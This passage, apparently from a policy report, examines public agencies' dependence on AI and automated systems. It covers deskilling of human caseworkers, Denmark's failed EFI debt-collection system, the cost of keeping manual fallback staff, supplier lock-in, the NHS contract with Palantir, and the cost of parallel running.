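- Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.
- Fan and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT improved the essays of a group of 117 people without any detectable effect on what they learned.

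*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that, among people solving logic puzzles, those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. This may be because weaker solvers were more likely to ask for help. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), such experiments do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss, and one earlier study found benefits from AI with no decline afterwards.

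These results apply more to the agency's recruits than to its veterans. In many offices, trainees learn on simple claims before moving to difficult ones, but the AI now handles the simple ones. A recruit who starts on difficult claims, with an assistant that offers the answer, is in much the same position as the engineers working with the new library.

There is little evidence about public officials themselves. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) warns that caseworkers who hand critical tasks to a capable assistant may lose their skills through lack of practice, but it does not measure this. An agency could collect the evidence by testing how well staff handle claims without the AI, before introducing the system and every year afterwards. Sánchez proposes similar tests for hospitals, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how often to run them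 or how small a decline they could detect.

### Denmark's debt collectors

In 2015 Denmark shut down EFI, the system that collected debts to the state, and restoring normal collection took years. EFI followed rules that programmers had written and was not AI.

Denmark had decided in 2005 to bring the collection of 490 types of public debt under its tax administration, SKAT, according to Accenture's *Overlay Report* (2015), which the tax ministry commissioned from the consulting firm. EFI would then collect them with very little human help. SKAT planned to save 315 person-years of work, according to a report by the national audit office, Rigsrevisionen's *Report on SKAT's (the Danish customs and tax administration) system modernization project* (2015). The whole programme of new tax systems, of which EFI was the costliest part, ran up to five years late and cost about DKK 1.5 billion, almost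 three times the plan. (A krone was then worth about 15 US cents.)

The first part of EFI went into use in September 2013. SKAT already knew that the old records contained errors that would pass into EFI, including wrong limitation periods, which determine when a debt becomes too old to collect. According to Rigsrevisionen's *Report on SKAT's management of arrears* (2014), SKAT listed faults to correct before the launch, but did not plan how many staff would be needed to do by hand what EFI could not yet do, or for how long. Accenture found that the project had run only 54 percent of its planned tests. EFI had about 1,000 errors after the launch and nearly as many two years later. Most of its automation stayed off, and it could process only very simple cases.

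In September 2014 SKAT assigned 80 percent of its collection staff to sorting out the problems until the end of the year. That left the equivalent of about 240 of its 1,200 full-time collection staff to collect debts. A year later the government closed EFI because of serious errors, including unlawful collection. The Danish Debt Collection Agency's *In case of debt collection errors* explains that the agency reviewed payments from September 2013 to September 2015 to find debts that might have been too old to collect.

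Accenture had recommended phasing the system out gradually and looking into a minimal temporary replacement. After the closure, only DMI remained, the half of the system that stored the debts. Accenture had concluded that neither half could do any useful collecting without the other. Rigsrevisionen noted that DMI offered few ways of enforcing payment, which also affected police fines.

Arrears rose by DKK 19.3 billion between June 2015 and June 2016, to about 91.7 billion, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Danes owe the state over 90 billion kroner on unpaid tax* (2016). That is almost as much as the ministry receives in new claims in a year, about DKK 20 billion. Some of the increase came before the closure, and some was probably interest, but Denmark was likely collecting very little.

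The replacement, PSRM, was an American product designed for tax authorities. Parliament's finance committee approved DKK 1.1 billion for it in 2016, and the ministry expected to finish developing it by the end of 2018. But Rigsrevisionen's *The development of a new tax recovery system (PSRM)* (2019) found that by August 2019 only 47 of the roughly 800 public bodies that send in debts were using it, some of them only partly. Arrears had reached about DKK 118 billion by the end of 2018. The system had become unstable even with a moderate number of debts, and the ministry had not tested it at peak load. The auditors thought Denmark might not be able to collect debts for all the public bodies until the end of 2020 or later.

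Collection recovered. The agency collected DKK 12.6 billion in 2022 and credited PSRM, which can deduct debts from wages and tax rebates, according to The Local's *Denmark uses new method to collect debt from public* (2023). But a large amount of debt was still stuck in an old system that year, according to The Local's *Danish agency criticised for failure to collect child support debts from abroad* (2023). Netcompany, the supplier, says on its undated page *The Danish Ministry of Taxation debt collection* that PSRM has taken over DKK 28.5 billion of debt from the old system.

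### Lost staff or bad data?

When Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, stopped most collection in 2014, it still had its collection staff and was using them to correct errors. The audit figures do not show that Denmark cut its collectors before the automated system failed. In January 2015 SKAT still expected the saving of 315 person-years no earlier than 2016, and across the whole modernisation programme it could document a saving of only 190 of an estimated 905 person-years. Because the figures cover only what SKAT could document, collectors may have left earlier for other reasons.

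Errors in the records would have stopped a larger workforce too. A collector who rings a debtor has to know whether the debt is still legally enforceable. DMI stored a debt's expiry date in at least two places, and the dates did not always match. Some claims had no liability attached, so nobody could collect them. Accenture and the government's lawyers reviewed more than 30 million claims. If checking a claim by hand takes ten minutes, checking 30 million would take 5 million hours, or about 3,300 person-years. SKAT's 1,200 collectors would have spent 2.8 years on it and collected nothing in the meantime. With 315 more people, they would have finished about seven months sooner.

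By this rough estimate, bad data did far more harm than missing staff. The legal scholar Hanne Marie Motzfeldt, whom the Eticas Foundation quotes, blamed mistakes in EFI's "data, design, programming and integration" and did not list staffing. PSRM's slow start also supports this, since poor data quality was one reason public bodies joined it late. Staffing mattered in a narrower sense, because SKAT had not planned the manual work. In July 2015 there was still no complete description of what EFI was supposed to do, so collectors who wanted to take over a process could not look up how it worked.

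AI could also leave staff with wrong records. If a model misreads claimants' incomes for two years, the caseworkers who take over will have to work from those errors. A fallback therefore needs reliable records as well as trained people, and an agency that never decides claims by hand is unlikely to discover that its records are wrong.

### The price of staying in practice

Suppose a caseworker costs the benefits agency £45,000 a year, including pension and office costs. Hiring the 1,600 caseworkers it lacks would cost £72 million a year. The agency can keep part of that capacity for much less.

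A staffing floor is a minimum number of trained posts that managers may not cut. A floor of 100 posts on top of the present 400 would cost £4.5 million a year. It keeps trained staff employed, but they will lose the skill it is meant to protect if they spend their days approving the AI's decisions.

Caseworkers can stay in practice by deciding a fixed share of claims without seeing the AI's answer. Five percent of 20,000 weekly claims is 1,000, which takes 100 caseworkers at ten claims each. These can be the same 100 caseworkers the staffing floor protects, so the agency does not need to pay for extra staff. If the claims are simple and take half as long, 50 caseworkers are enough.

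The agency can also use the hand-worked claims to check whether the AI's answers are getting worse, provided it picks the claims at random and runs the AI on them separately. If people and the AI disagree on 3 percent of 1,000 claims, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so the agency would notice a rise to 5 percent within a week or two.

The 100 caseworkers add little capacity in an emergency. If the AI stopped for eight weeks, the backlog would reach 120,000 claims with their help, instead of 128,000. They are more useful as trainers. Suppose the AI stops for good, and the agency finds 500 suitable recruits immediately and another 500 every 12 weeks. Each of the 100 trains five recruits at a time for 12 weeks and decides no claims during the training. After 36 weeks, the agency has 1,500 new caseworkers and can keep up with new claims by hand. By then the backlog is about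 396,000 claims, or nearly 20 weeks' worth, although the agency has decided that nobody should wait more than four extra weeks. Without the 100, the agency would have to take trainers from the caseworkers who handle difficult claims, some of whom may not have decided a simple claim for years.

Rotation spreads the practice more widely. All 500 caseworkers could take turns processing claims by hand, one week in five. If each caseworker loses half a day settling in each turn, the agency loses 50 working days a week, the equivalent of ten full-time staff, at a cost of £450,000 a year. *Flying the Needles* recommends a similar arrangement for long-haul pilots, who could switch to short-haul flights more often. It is not known whether one week in five is enough for caseworkers.

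An agency that cannot rotate all its staff through the work has to choose whom to keep in practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) presents an economic model of a firm whose AI outperforms its workers but sometimes fails. If workers cannot leave, the firm does best to involve the least skilled the most, because they gain the most skill from the same amount of practice. If workers can move to other employers, the firm may do better to invest in its more skilled workers, because they value jobs that build their skills. The model assumes that the firm maximises profit, and the researchers did not test it on real workplaces. But it does fit public agencies with fixed pay bands in one respect, because their managers cannot simply outbid other employers.

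In a switch-off drill, the agency turns the AI off for a set time and measures what staff can do without it. The AI decides about 3,200 claims per working day. If the agency has spare capacity of 2,000 claims a week, it can catch up after a one-day drill in about a week and a half. Four such drills a year would delay about 12,800 claims and let the agency replace its assumed ten claims per caseworker with a measured figure. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was not possible. For caseworkers, a simulator could simply be a set of closed files with known correct decisions.

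Managers should avoid using the drill results to judge individuals. Airline pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear flight-data monitoring will flag their mistakes, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade report. Most of the pilots and other staff surveyed also thought simulator practice was not enough without practice in normal operations.

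| Measure | Yearly price for the agency | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 protected posts | £4.5 million | People |
| 5% of claims by hand | Nothing extra, if the same 100 do it | Trainers, and a check on the AI |
| Rotation through those claims | About £450,000 more | Recent practice for all 500 caseworkers |
| Four one-day drills | About 12,800 delayed claims | A measured fallback capacity |
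| Staff for every claim | £72 million | Full manual service |

### Is it worth doing work by hand?

Manual work can be worse for the public. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while the standard reading by two radiologists found 5.0. A service that screened 1,000 women a week without AI to keep its doctors in practice would find about 1.4 fewer cancers a week, or more than 70 a year.

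The person can instead decide first and then consult the AI before the decision takes effect. Singh and colleagues list this among the methods institutions already use. A caseworker would record her decision, compare it with the AI's, and look again if they differ. The claimant benefits from both judgments, but the process takes more staff time. The caseworker's practice may be less realistic if she knows a check will follow, so the agency would still need occasional drills without one. The agency could exempt claimants in urgent need from manual handling, but the sample would then no longer represent all claims.

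Spare capacity is also hard to fund. The 100 caseworkers decide real claims, but a finance ministry will see that the AI could decide them at very little cost. The better the AI performs, the harder the money is to defend, even though that is when staff get the least practice. The agency needs to show what it would gain. Suppose a stop long enough to require retraining happens once in ten years. The 100 posts would cost £45 million over that time. If the agency would otherwise need 12 weeks to get trainers ready, the posts keep at least 192,000 claims out of the backlog, at about £230 each. That seems a reasonable price for people who would otherwise wait months for their rent money, but not for people reporting a change of address. An agency whose claimants can wait could fairly decline to pay it, as NATS declined to hire 200 extra people to enter flight plans.

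A standby AI model from another supplier might be a cheaper fallback, since it would need a licence and regular testing instead of a hundred salaries. It could also take over all 16,000 claims the AI handles each week, which no realistic number of trainers could do. If the first supplier went bankrupt or doubled its price, the standby would be much more useful than a few people who still know the work. For the simplest claims, a program with fixed rules that staff can read might do just as well.

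A standby system is less useful if it shares a weakness with the main one. NATS's backup shut down within seconds because it ran the same software as the main system. Denmark's stopgap held the same faulty debt records as the system it stood in for. Suppose each of two AI systems has a 2 percent chance of being unusable in a given month. If their failures are unrelated, both will be out in about one month in 2,500. If a quarter of the failures come from something that affects both, such as a corrupted wage feed or a cloud provider, that rises to about one month in 190. Using different suppliers reduces this risk, but both systems would probably still read the same wage records, and a court ruling against automated benefit decisions would stop them both.

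Before relying on the standby, the agency must also check whether the standby's decisions are right. That requires caseworkers who can decide a claim on their own, and they could compare them with the decisions on the 1,000 claims worked by hand each week.

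## Contracts and data that allow a change of supplier

A standby model from a second supplier helps the benefits agency only if the agency is free to move its work there. That depends partly on its contract with the current supplier, which may be years old, and partly on how closely its data, software and working habits have since become tied to that supplier. Lock-in can develop in any of these areas, and a contract term that addresses one usually does little for the others.

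### Data formats and transfer fees

The agency's claim files and payment records probably sit on computers that its supplier runs. If the supplier stores them in a format that only its own software can read, a competitor may be unable to load them, even if the agency owns them. The contract can prevent this by giving the agency the right to export all the data at any time in an open format, which is one whose specification anyone can read and use.

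A contract that requires the supplier to hand over all data needs to define "all". Suppose a claimant appeals against a refusal from two years ago, and the agency has changed supplier since. The agency has to know which documents the AI read, what it answered and whether a caseworker changed the result. If the contract defines the data as the claimant's details and the amount paid, the supplier can keep the logs that record this.

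Cloud companies often charge customers for moving data out. If the agency holds 100 terabytes and the fee is 7 pence a gigabyte, leaving costs about £7,000, which is less than the cost of employing one caseworker for two months. Fees matter more for a hospital with millions of scans, or for an office that sends data to a second supplier every day. An export that the new supplier cannot load will usually cost far more than the fee. The agency can test for this once a year by exporting a month's claims, loading them into a different database and checking that the number of claims and the total paid still match.

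### Work built inside a supplier's platform

Most of the effort goes into what the agency builds on top of its data. Engineers decide what counts as income, how a claim links to a household, who has to approve a large payment and what a caseworker sees on the screen. The agreed set of things, such as claims and households, and the links between them are called a data model. It can take years to get right because it records many small decisions about how the office works.

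The contract should give the agency ownership of the custom work it pays for. This lets the agency copy the work, but the work may not run on another platform. A calculation written in a common programming language will run almost anywhere after some adjustment, but a screen built from the supplier's own components will run only on the supplier's platform, so the agency would have to rebuild it after switching.

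The supplier's engineers also know things nobody wrote down, such as why the wage feed skips one employer or which nightly job fails at the end of the month. A knowledge-transfer term requires them to teach the customer's staff, or the next supplier, before the contract ends. This only works if the customer employs someone who can understand what the engineers explain.

### Prompts, tests and retired models

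The agency may have spent months adjusting its prompts to suit one model. Before it switches to another, it needs a set of claims with known correct decisions, so that it can see what the new model gets wrong and rewrite the prompts. The 1,000 claims a week that caseworkers decide by hand would provide about 52,000 a year. A contractor often writes the prompts and the tests, so the contract should state that both belong to the agency.

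The agency may have to change models even if it is happy with the one it has. Suppliers retire old versions because each one they keep running uses computing power. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. Suppose the agency needs two weeks to test the replacement, four to rewrite its prompts, two to test again and two for its security team to approve the change. That takes 70 days, so with 60 days' notice the old model would be retired 10 days before the new one was ready.

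A contract can set a longer notice period, such as a year, and keep both the old and new versions available for part of it. It can also bar the supplier from swapping versions without telling the customer. An agency that uses an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, can keep its copy for as long as it likes, but has to run the model and fix its security problems itself.

### Security approvals and cheap pilots

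Even with portable data and prompts, an agency cannot change supplier quickly if it has cleared only one to handle claimants' records. In the United States, a cloud service generally needs authorisation under a federal programme called FedRAMP before agencies can use it for their data, and such approvals can take many months. The agency can reduce the delay by approving several models at the start and writing a contract that lets it order from any of them. The Pentagon has moved towards several suppliers' models since it began removing Claude. Approvals need renewing, however, and a manager looking for savings may well drop unused ones.

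Lock-in often starts with a pilot that costs almost nothing, a pattern critics call "land and expand". In August 2025 the General Services Administration announced that OpenAI would offer ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. An agency can learn little from such an offer about the price in the second year, and by then its staff may have built their routines around the product. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority is running a three-month trial of Palantir's software that could lead to a full procurement, according to europeanpowell, a newsletter that opposes the company's role in government.

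When a supplier offers a cheap pilot, an agency can agree the price of the full service before the pilot begins, or require an open competition before the pilot becomes a service. The agency should also be able to take its data and prompts with it when the pilot ends. Otherwise the supplier that ran the pilot has an advantage in the competition that its rivals cannot match.

### The American and European rules

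In April 2025 the White House budget office issued M-25-22, a memorandum on buying AI. It directs agencies to protect themselves from lock-in with contract terms on knowledge transfer, data and model portability, and clear licensing and pricing. It also asks for notice before a vendor adds new AI features. The rules cover contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after the memorandum, which means from the end of September 2025. They also apply when an agency uses an option to extend an older contract after that date. Applying the rules at extension is sensible because an agency in a hurry to extend a contract is likely to leave the old terms unchanged.

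The memorandum exempts AI in national security systems, AI built into common commercial products such as word processors, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally without the agency asking for it. An agency could therefore come to rely on AI in ordinary office software without these protections.

The European Union's Data Act gives customers a legal right to switch providers. It has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers cloud services, including software rented over the internet. A customer can give notice that it wants to move to another provider or to its own computers, and the contract cannot require more than two months' notice. After the notice period, the provider normally has 30 days to help the customer move while keeping the service going. If the provider can justify why 30 days is technically unfeasible, it may take up to seven months. The customer may also extend the period.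 Until 12 January 2027 providers can charge for switching, but no more than it costs them. After that, switching must be free.

Some exemptions apply where government buyers are likely to need help. The ban on switching charges and some of the compatibility rules do not apply to a service that the provider mostly custom-built for one customer and does not sell widely. The switching rules also exempt limited-time test versions, which include many pilots. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for custom services under contracts signed before the Act began to apply.

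### The NHS Federated Data Platform

The Data Act does not apply in the United Kingdom, so the National Health Service in England has to rely on the terms it negotiated. Its Federated Data Platform draws on a hospital's separate systems so that staff can see waiting lists, operating theatres and free beds together. Each participating hospital trust has its own copy, as does each integrated care board, which plans health care for an area. NHS England, the national body, runs another. The platform sits on top of existing data (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, House of Commons Library).

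Most of the platform is ordinary data software. The Department of Health and Social Care (2026) told Parliament in August that the platform also includes AI capability, through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. The lessons about data, workflows and contracts also apply to AI, which agencies often run on platforms like this one. The case provides little guidance on prompts or retired models.

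NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023 to a group led by Palantir, with Accenture, PwC, Carnall Farrar and the NHS support organisation NECS. It was worth up to £330 million over seven years, although the MP Martin Wrigley put the figure at "approaching £500 million" in a debate in April 2026 (Hansard, 2026). Palantir had begun pandemic data work for the NHS in 2020 with a £1 contract, and a £23 million deal followed that December.

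NHS England's *Contract explainer* sets out the terms of the contract, which began in March 2024. The NHS committed to three years, with options to extend by two years, then one, then one more, until March 2031 at the latest. The platform lets users export data at any time, and the contract covers moving data and services to another supplier or back to the NHS. The NHS owns the work it commissions. Its own staff develop and run many of the national tools, and other companies can offer applications through a "Solution Exchange".

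The NHS had a choice about whether to extend its contract with Palantir beyond March 2027, though people usually call this a break clause. Ayub Bhayat, who is responsible for the platform at NHS England, told MPs that the NHS had to give Palantir 90 days' notice if it was not extending, which made December 2026 the deadline (Health and Social Care Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The contract also obliges Palantir to provide bridging support for up to 24 months after it ends, according to Hegarty's *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* (2026). Hegarty works for Foxglove, a campaign group that wants Palantir out of the NHS.

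On paper, these terms deal with nearly every layer of lock-in that applies to ordinary software. Ministers have been less precise. In July 2025 an MP asked which export formats the contract specified and how Palantir would hand over the code. A health minister's written answer, *NHS* (Smyth, 2025), refers to "comprehensive audit and exit mechanisms" and links to the contract, but names no format. Another MP asked that month whether NHS England had stress-tested moving its data structures and dashboards to other vendors' platforms. Smyth replied that the NHS builds its products with open-source tools such as Python and Spark, which other companies' platforms can also use.

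### Who owns what the NHS built?

Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister responsible, told the Health and Social Care Committee in June 2026 that the NHS owned the intellectual property in the tools and could take them to a new supplier. A year earlier, Smyth had been more precise, saying that the NHS keeps the data models and products it funds or develops, while each side keeps its "background" intellectual property. For Palantir, that includes Foundry, the commercial software the platform is built on.

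Tom Bartlett, who led the 150-person NHS England team that built the platform, describes in *Inside FDP* how the NHS products use particular features of Foundry. Wrigley, who had studied the contract, told the committee hearing that it was the first he had seen to deal with "know-how", and that all of it belonged to Palantir. He said the NHS takes out whatever it brings in, but most of the rest ends up shared.

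The argument is sharpest over the Canonical Data Model, the NHS's common way of describing things like patients, beds and dates. According to Smyth, every party that connects to the platform has to use it, and NHS England has published it on the code-sharing site GitHub. In principle, another supplier could build a platform around it. But olizilla (2025) writes in a blog post, *The Canonical Data Model and the FDP*, that Palantir's tools generate the published version automatically, and asks what it means to own a custom interface to somebody else's product.

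Matt Hennessy, chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault that contains tools as well as deposit boxes. A customer who moves to another bank takes the contents of the box but leaves some of the tools behind. Nigel Shadbolt, who chairs the Open Data Institute, advised the committee to get a warranty from Palantir that the data model contains none of the company's property.

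Gill and the critics are both largely right, because they are talking about different things. The NHS has the legal right to take its designs elsewhere, but it would have to rebuild whatever depended on Foundry, and only a trial move would show how much that is. A trial would also need skilled people. Hennessy said the NHS had lost data specialists through voluntary redundancy because of its reforms. Bhayat accepted that the integrated care boards and NHS England would have fewer digital staff than when the contract began.

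### How many trusts depended on it?

In June 2026 Gill said the platform was "live" at 139 trusts. But *Palantir's controversial NHS contract* (Marsden, 2026), citing the London Review of Books, reports that 52 of those trusts used none of the platform's applications. That is 37 percent, and it leaves 87 trusts using at least one.

The Guardian reached a similar conclusion from more than 100 freedom of information requests, according to UA.News' *29 NHS trusts have not launched or do not use Palantir system*. Twenty-nine of the trusts that NHS England listed as benefiting from the Palantir system replied that it was not live or that they did not use its applications. University Hospitals of North Midlands had no plans to deploy it. Torbay and South Devon did not use it in operational work, but NHS England counted the trust as active because the data-transfer infrastructure was in place. NHS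 England responded that almost 140 trusts had reported benefits, and it has explained that the list includes trusts that use the platform only for internal analysis.

A trust that uses none of the platform's applications could presumably lose it with little disruption. The two counts therefore suggest that trusts depended on the platform much less than the word "live" implies, but they give little information about the places that depended on it heavily. Bhayat told MPs that the NHS ran its covid, flu, measles and meningitis B vaccine programmes through the platform, and a single national programme can matter more than dozens of trusts that use no applications. Hennessy thought that hospitals which had previously relied on spreadsheets and written records benefited most and also faced the greatest risk of lock-in. Without the platform, those hospitals would have to go back to spreadsheets.

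A gradual exit is easier because some trusts depend on the supplier less than others. Trusts without applications could leave first, followed by those with a good local system. But in April 2026 another minister's written answer, *NHS* (Ahmed, 2026), repeated the expectation that every provider and care board would join and start using the core products by 2028/29. Bhayat later told MPs that this was not a mandate and that trusts with better tools could keep them, but the NHS was still adding users while it was supposed to be deciding whether to leave.

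### The calls to leave

Two parliamentary committees wanted ministers to use the break date. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had reported in *Rewiring the state* on 3 June 2026 that lock-in was one of four barriers to digital government, and that ministers seemed "worryingly comfortable" with it. It urged the government to develop a replacement in-house or find a British supplier (*MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). After its own hearing, the health committee wrote to Gill asking for an alternative in time for spring, in the "interest of public confidence" (Morning Star, *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir*).

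In its October reply to the technology committee, the government promised a strategy to end lock-in but neither committed to the break clause nor ruled it out, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

The June hearing had already shown how little preparation there was. The health committee's chair, Layla Moran, asked whether the NHS had a programme of work for a possible exit. Gill said yes, and Bhayat explained that the programme was the contract review, which he expected to finish in early autumn. He did not know whether a new supplier could be in place by March, and said that the original procurement had taken over 15 months. Rob Thompson, the department's chief digital officer, added that officials could work through the risks of a particular move only after they had decided to leave and chosen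 a winner. That is true of the final plan, but the NHS could still have moved one application in one hospital to see how long it took.

It was also unclear whether a replacement existed. Hennessy said that Greater Manchester's system could match anything the platform offered a care board, but he distinguished this from the software hospitals use to run their wards and theatres. Computer Weekly's *MPs heard Manchester is better than FDP. It seems they were misled*, an opinion article, makes the same distinction more forcefully, describing Manchester's system as a data warehouse with a shared care record. Shadbolt thought British firms had the talent to build an equivalent but would need time to form a consortium.

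### The decision of 16 November 2026

James Frith, Gill's successor as health innovation minister, told MPs on 16 November that Palantir would stay until March 2029. A procurement will start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now*). The new contract will emphasise open standards and leave more room for British technology, though foreign firms can bid. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid.

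Ministers justified the extension on the grounds of continuity of care. Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that their review had concluded a change of provider within four months would be too disruptive. Thompson had given a related reason in June, saying that the NHS would have to stop developing the platform while a new one caught up, so patients would lose improvements for some time.

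Hegarty called the four-month argument "frankly, nonsense", because Palantir would have had to support the service for up to two years after the contract ended. Palantir bases its case on benefits to patients. Tom Watson, a former Labour MP and now a senior vice president at the company, said it was proud to have helped deliver more operations, faster discharges and shorter waits for cancer results, according to The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029*.

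Palantir's claim is the hardest to check. NHS England has said that trusts using the platform carried out 117,539 more operations in a year, but acknowledged that it could not prove the platform was the cause. Imperial College London is leading an independent evaluation, with a final report due in 2029. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, was due to report on the platform this winter. Ministers committed to two more years before either report was published.

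On timing, Hegarty has the better of the argument, though not by much. The four months run to the break date, but the contract allowed the NHS to keep Palantir's support for much longer:

| Ministers' choice | Contract ends | Bridging support could last until | Time available from the November decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at the break date | March 2027 | March 2029 | About 28 months |
| Extend by two years, as they did | March 2029 | March 2031, if the term still applies | About 52 months |

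Thompson told MPs that an exit can take one to three years, usually with the procurement running alongside it. Twenty-eight months would be enough for a typical exit of that kind but not for the slowest. If the NHS had to finish the procurement before moving anything, and it took 15 months again, about 13 months would remain for the move. That is tight for a service used by about 87 hospital trusts, and the NHS would have had to start at once with fewer specialists than before. Much would also depend on how much Palantir could charge for bridging support and whether it had to do more than keep existing tools running.

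The government's timetable is tight too. An 18-month procurement that starts in July 2027 would end around the beginning of 2029, leaving three months to move the service. If it starts in December 2027, it would end after Palantir's contract does. Unless the 18 months include the move, the NHS will probably need the bridging support in 2029 that ministers chose not to use in 2027. It could also use the remaining one-year options in the original contract, if the extension preserved them. In *Email your MP* (2026), Foxglove asks ministers to publish the terms.

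The Ministry of Defence's £240.6 million agreement with Palantir ends in the same month, according to europeanpowell. If ministers want to replace the company in both places, two departments will compete for engineers who understand Foundry.

### The energy system operator

The National Energy System Operator, the publicly owned body that balances electricity supply and demand in Great Britain, awarded Palantir a £21.2 million contract on 25 August 2026 without a competition. According to europeanpowell, it used an exemption in the Procurement Act 2023 for cases with an "absence of competition for technical reasons". To use this exemption, a public body must conclude that only one supplier can do the work and that no reasonable alternative exists.

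The operator reportedly said that its critical processes now relied too heavily on Palantir for it to run a competition. The newsletter cites the news site Bebeez, which in turn cites the Financial Times, so the wording may differ from the operator's formal reason.

If the account is accurate, the operator's dependence on Palantir became its legal ground for buying more from the company without a tender. The exemption is reasonable at the time, because holding a tender should not put the electricity supply at risk. But an organisation that never prepares to switch suppliers can use the exemption again at the next renewal, with a stronger case each time. Contract terms can stop this only if someone acts on them between renewals. For instance, the operator could have a second supplier reproduce one of its less critical processes before the new contract runs out.

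### A break date without a replacement

The NHS had stronger exit terms than many customers and still stayed. How much such terms are worth on the break date depends on how early the customer starts preparing. Let D be the number of months needed to choose a new supplier and move the service, and S the number of months for which the old supplier must keep supporting it after the contract ends. The customer has to begin

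D − S

months before the break date.

For the NHS, D is 27 months, made up of a 15-month procurement and a one-year move, the quickest Thompson described. With 24 months of bridging support, the NHS had to begin the work three months before March 2027, which is also when notice was due. Without that support, it would have had to begin by the end of 2024, nine months after the platform started, when nobody could have known whether the platform was worth keeping. An exit at the break date was therefore possible only because of the bridging term, and only if the move went as quickly as officials thought it could.

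A three-year first term therefore gives the customer too little time to judge a system of this size and then replace it. A longer first term would run into the difficulty that Collingridge described. It is safer to keep the early break date and pay for a small amount of exit work from the first year. This work is useful even if the customer stays, because it shows whether the export loads and how much of the custom software runs elsewhere.

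Without that work, the customer has little to bargain with. On the morning of Frith's statement, Palantir's chief lobbyist emailed MPs to say the extension was a "certainty" (Hegarty, 2026, *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*). Palantir presumably knew the outcome by then, but it could have guessed months earlier, because Bhayat had told a public hearing in June that he did not know whether a replacement could be ready.

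The break date gave two committees a deadline to press for, and it forced ministers to defend staying and to name a date for the contract to end. If the NHS had signed for seven years outright, Palantir could have expected to stay until 2031 without anyone having to decide. Good Law Project, another campaign group, called the 2029 date "an incredible government climbdown". But the date rests on one minister's statement, which a successor could reverse if the contract allows.

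Some exit terms also work better than others when the supplier fails. A bankrupt company cannot provide two years of bridging support, even if its contract requires it. The NHS has "step-in rights", which let it take control of the service in an extreme event, but to use them it would need staff who can run Foundry without Palantir's help. A recent copy of the data in a format that other software can read is the only protection that requires no help from the supplier when it fails.

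Gill told the committee that the housing department had replaced Palantir's software for the Homes for Ukraine scheme, which is much smaller than the NHS platform. Before the 2027 procurement opens, the NHS could run its own test at a trust that uses the platform to schedule operations. Another supplier would rebuild the scheduling tool from the NHS's own designs, and the NHS would record how many weeks it took and which parts the supplier had to rewrite. Bidders could use the results to price the rest of the move, and ministers would know well before March 2029 whether three months was enough.

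## Paying for the old and the new system at once

A replacement can work well in a trial at one hospital and still fail when the whole service moves to it. Governments therefore often run the old and new systems, or a system and its manual fallback, at the same time for a while. They pay for both during this period, which is called parallel running.

### Forms of parallel running

Suppose the invented benefits agency wants to replace the AI that decides 16,000 claims a week with one from another supplier. It could arrange the overlap in several ways:

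- Run the new system unseen. The new AI decides every claim, but only the old AI's decisions reach claimants. Engineers call this shadow running. It protects claimants from the new system's mistakes while the agency counts them, but it does not show how staff and claimants would react to the new decisions.
- Let both systems decide, and compare the results before anything goes out. The agency acts on a decision when the two agree, and a caseworker settles the rest. This catches a mistake by either system unless both make the same one. Claims take longer, because each has to wait for two decisions and perhaps for a caseworker.
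- Move one group at a time. Claimants in one town move first, and others follow if the results are good. A fault harms only the people who have already moved, provided the agency leaves enough time between groups to notice it. The old system has to keep running until the last group has left.
- Move everyone, but keep the old system or a manual team on standby. This protects against faults that the tests missed. The standby only works if its records stay up to date and staff remember how to use it.

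An agency can combine these approaches. It might run the new AI in shadow for six months, then move claimants to it town by town, and keep the old AI on standby for a few months after the last town has switched.

### The cost of an overlap

Let N be the new system's monthly running cost, K the monthly cost of comparing results and correcting differences, and m the number of months for which both systems run. Then

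extra cost = (N + K) × m.

The formula leaves out the old system's cost because the government would be paying it anyway. Suppose the old system costs £3 million a month, the new one £2 million, and comparing the two £0.5 million. Each month of overlap costs an extra £2.5 million, so 18 months cost £45 million. Once the old system is off, the government saves £1 million a month and recovers the £45 million in 3.75 years. If the switch-off is 12 months late, the overlap costs another £30 million and the payback takes 6.25 years.

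Those figures leave out the cost of building the new system. If that was £60 million, the payback would take 8.75 years without the slip and 11.25 years with it. The new system's monthly price matters even more. At £2.5 million a month instead of £2 million, the 18-month overlap costs £54 million and the later saving halves. The payback then takes nine years, excluding building costs, and the government may well be replacing the system again by then.

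A delay before the new system works is cheaper than a later one, because nobody is paying to run the new system yet. In the example, a lost year would cost £12 million in missed savings, plus the project team's wages.

The formula also covers returning work to staff. The benefits agency would need 1,600 more caseworkers, who would together cost £6 million a month. If they worked alongside the AI for six months before the agency switched it off, the overlap would cost £36 million in salaries alone. Unless the AI cost more than the caseworkers, the agency would never recover that money, so it would need a reason other than saving money to return the work to staff.

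### Britain's Emergency Services Network

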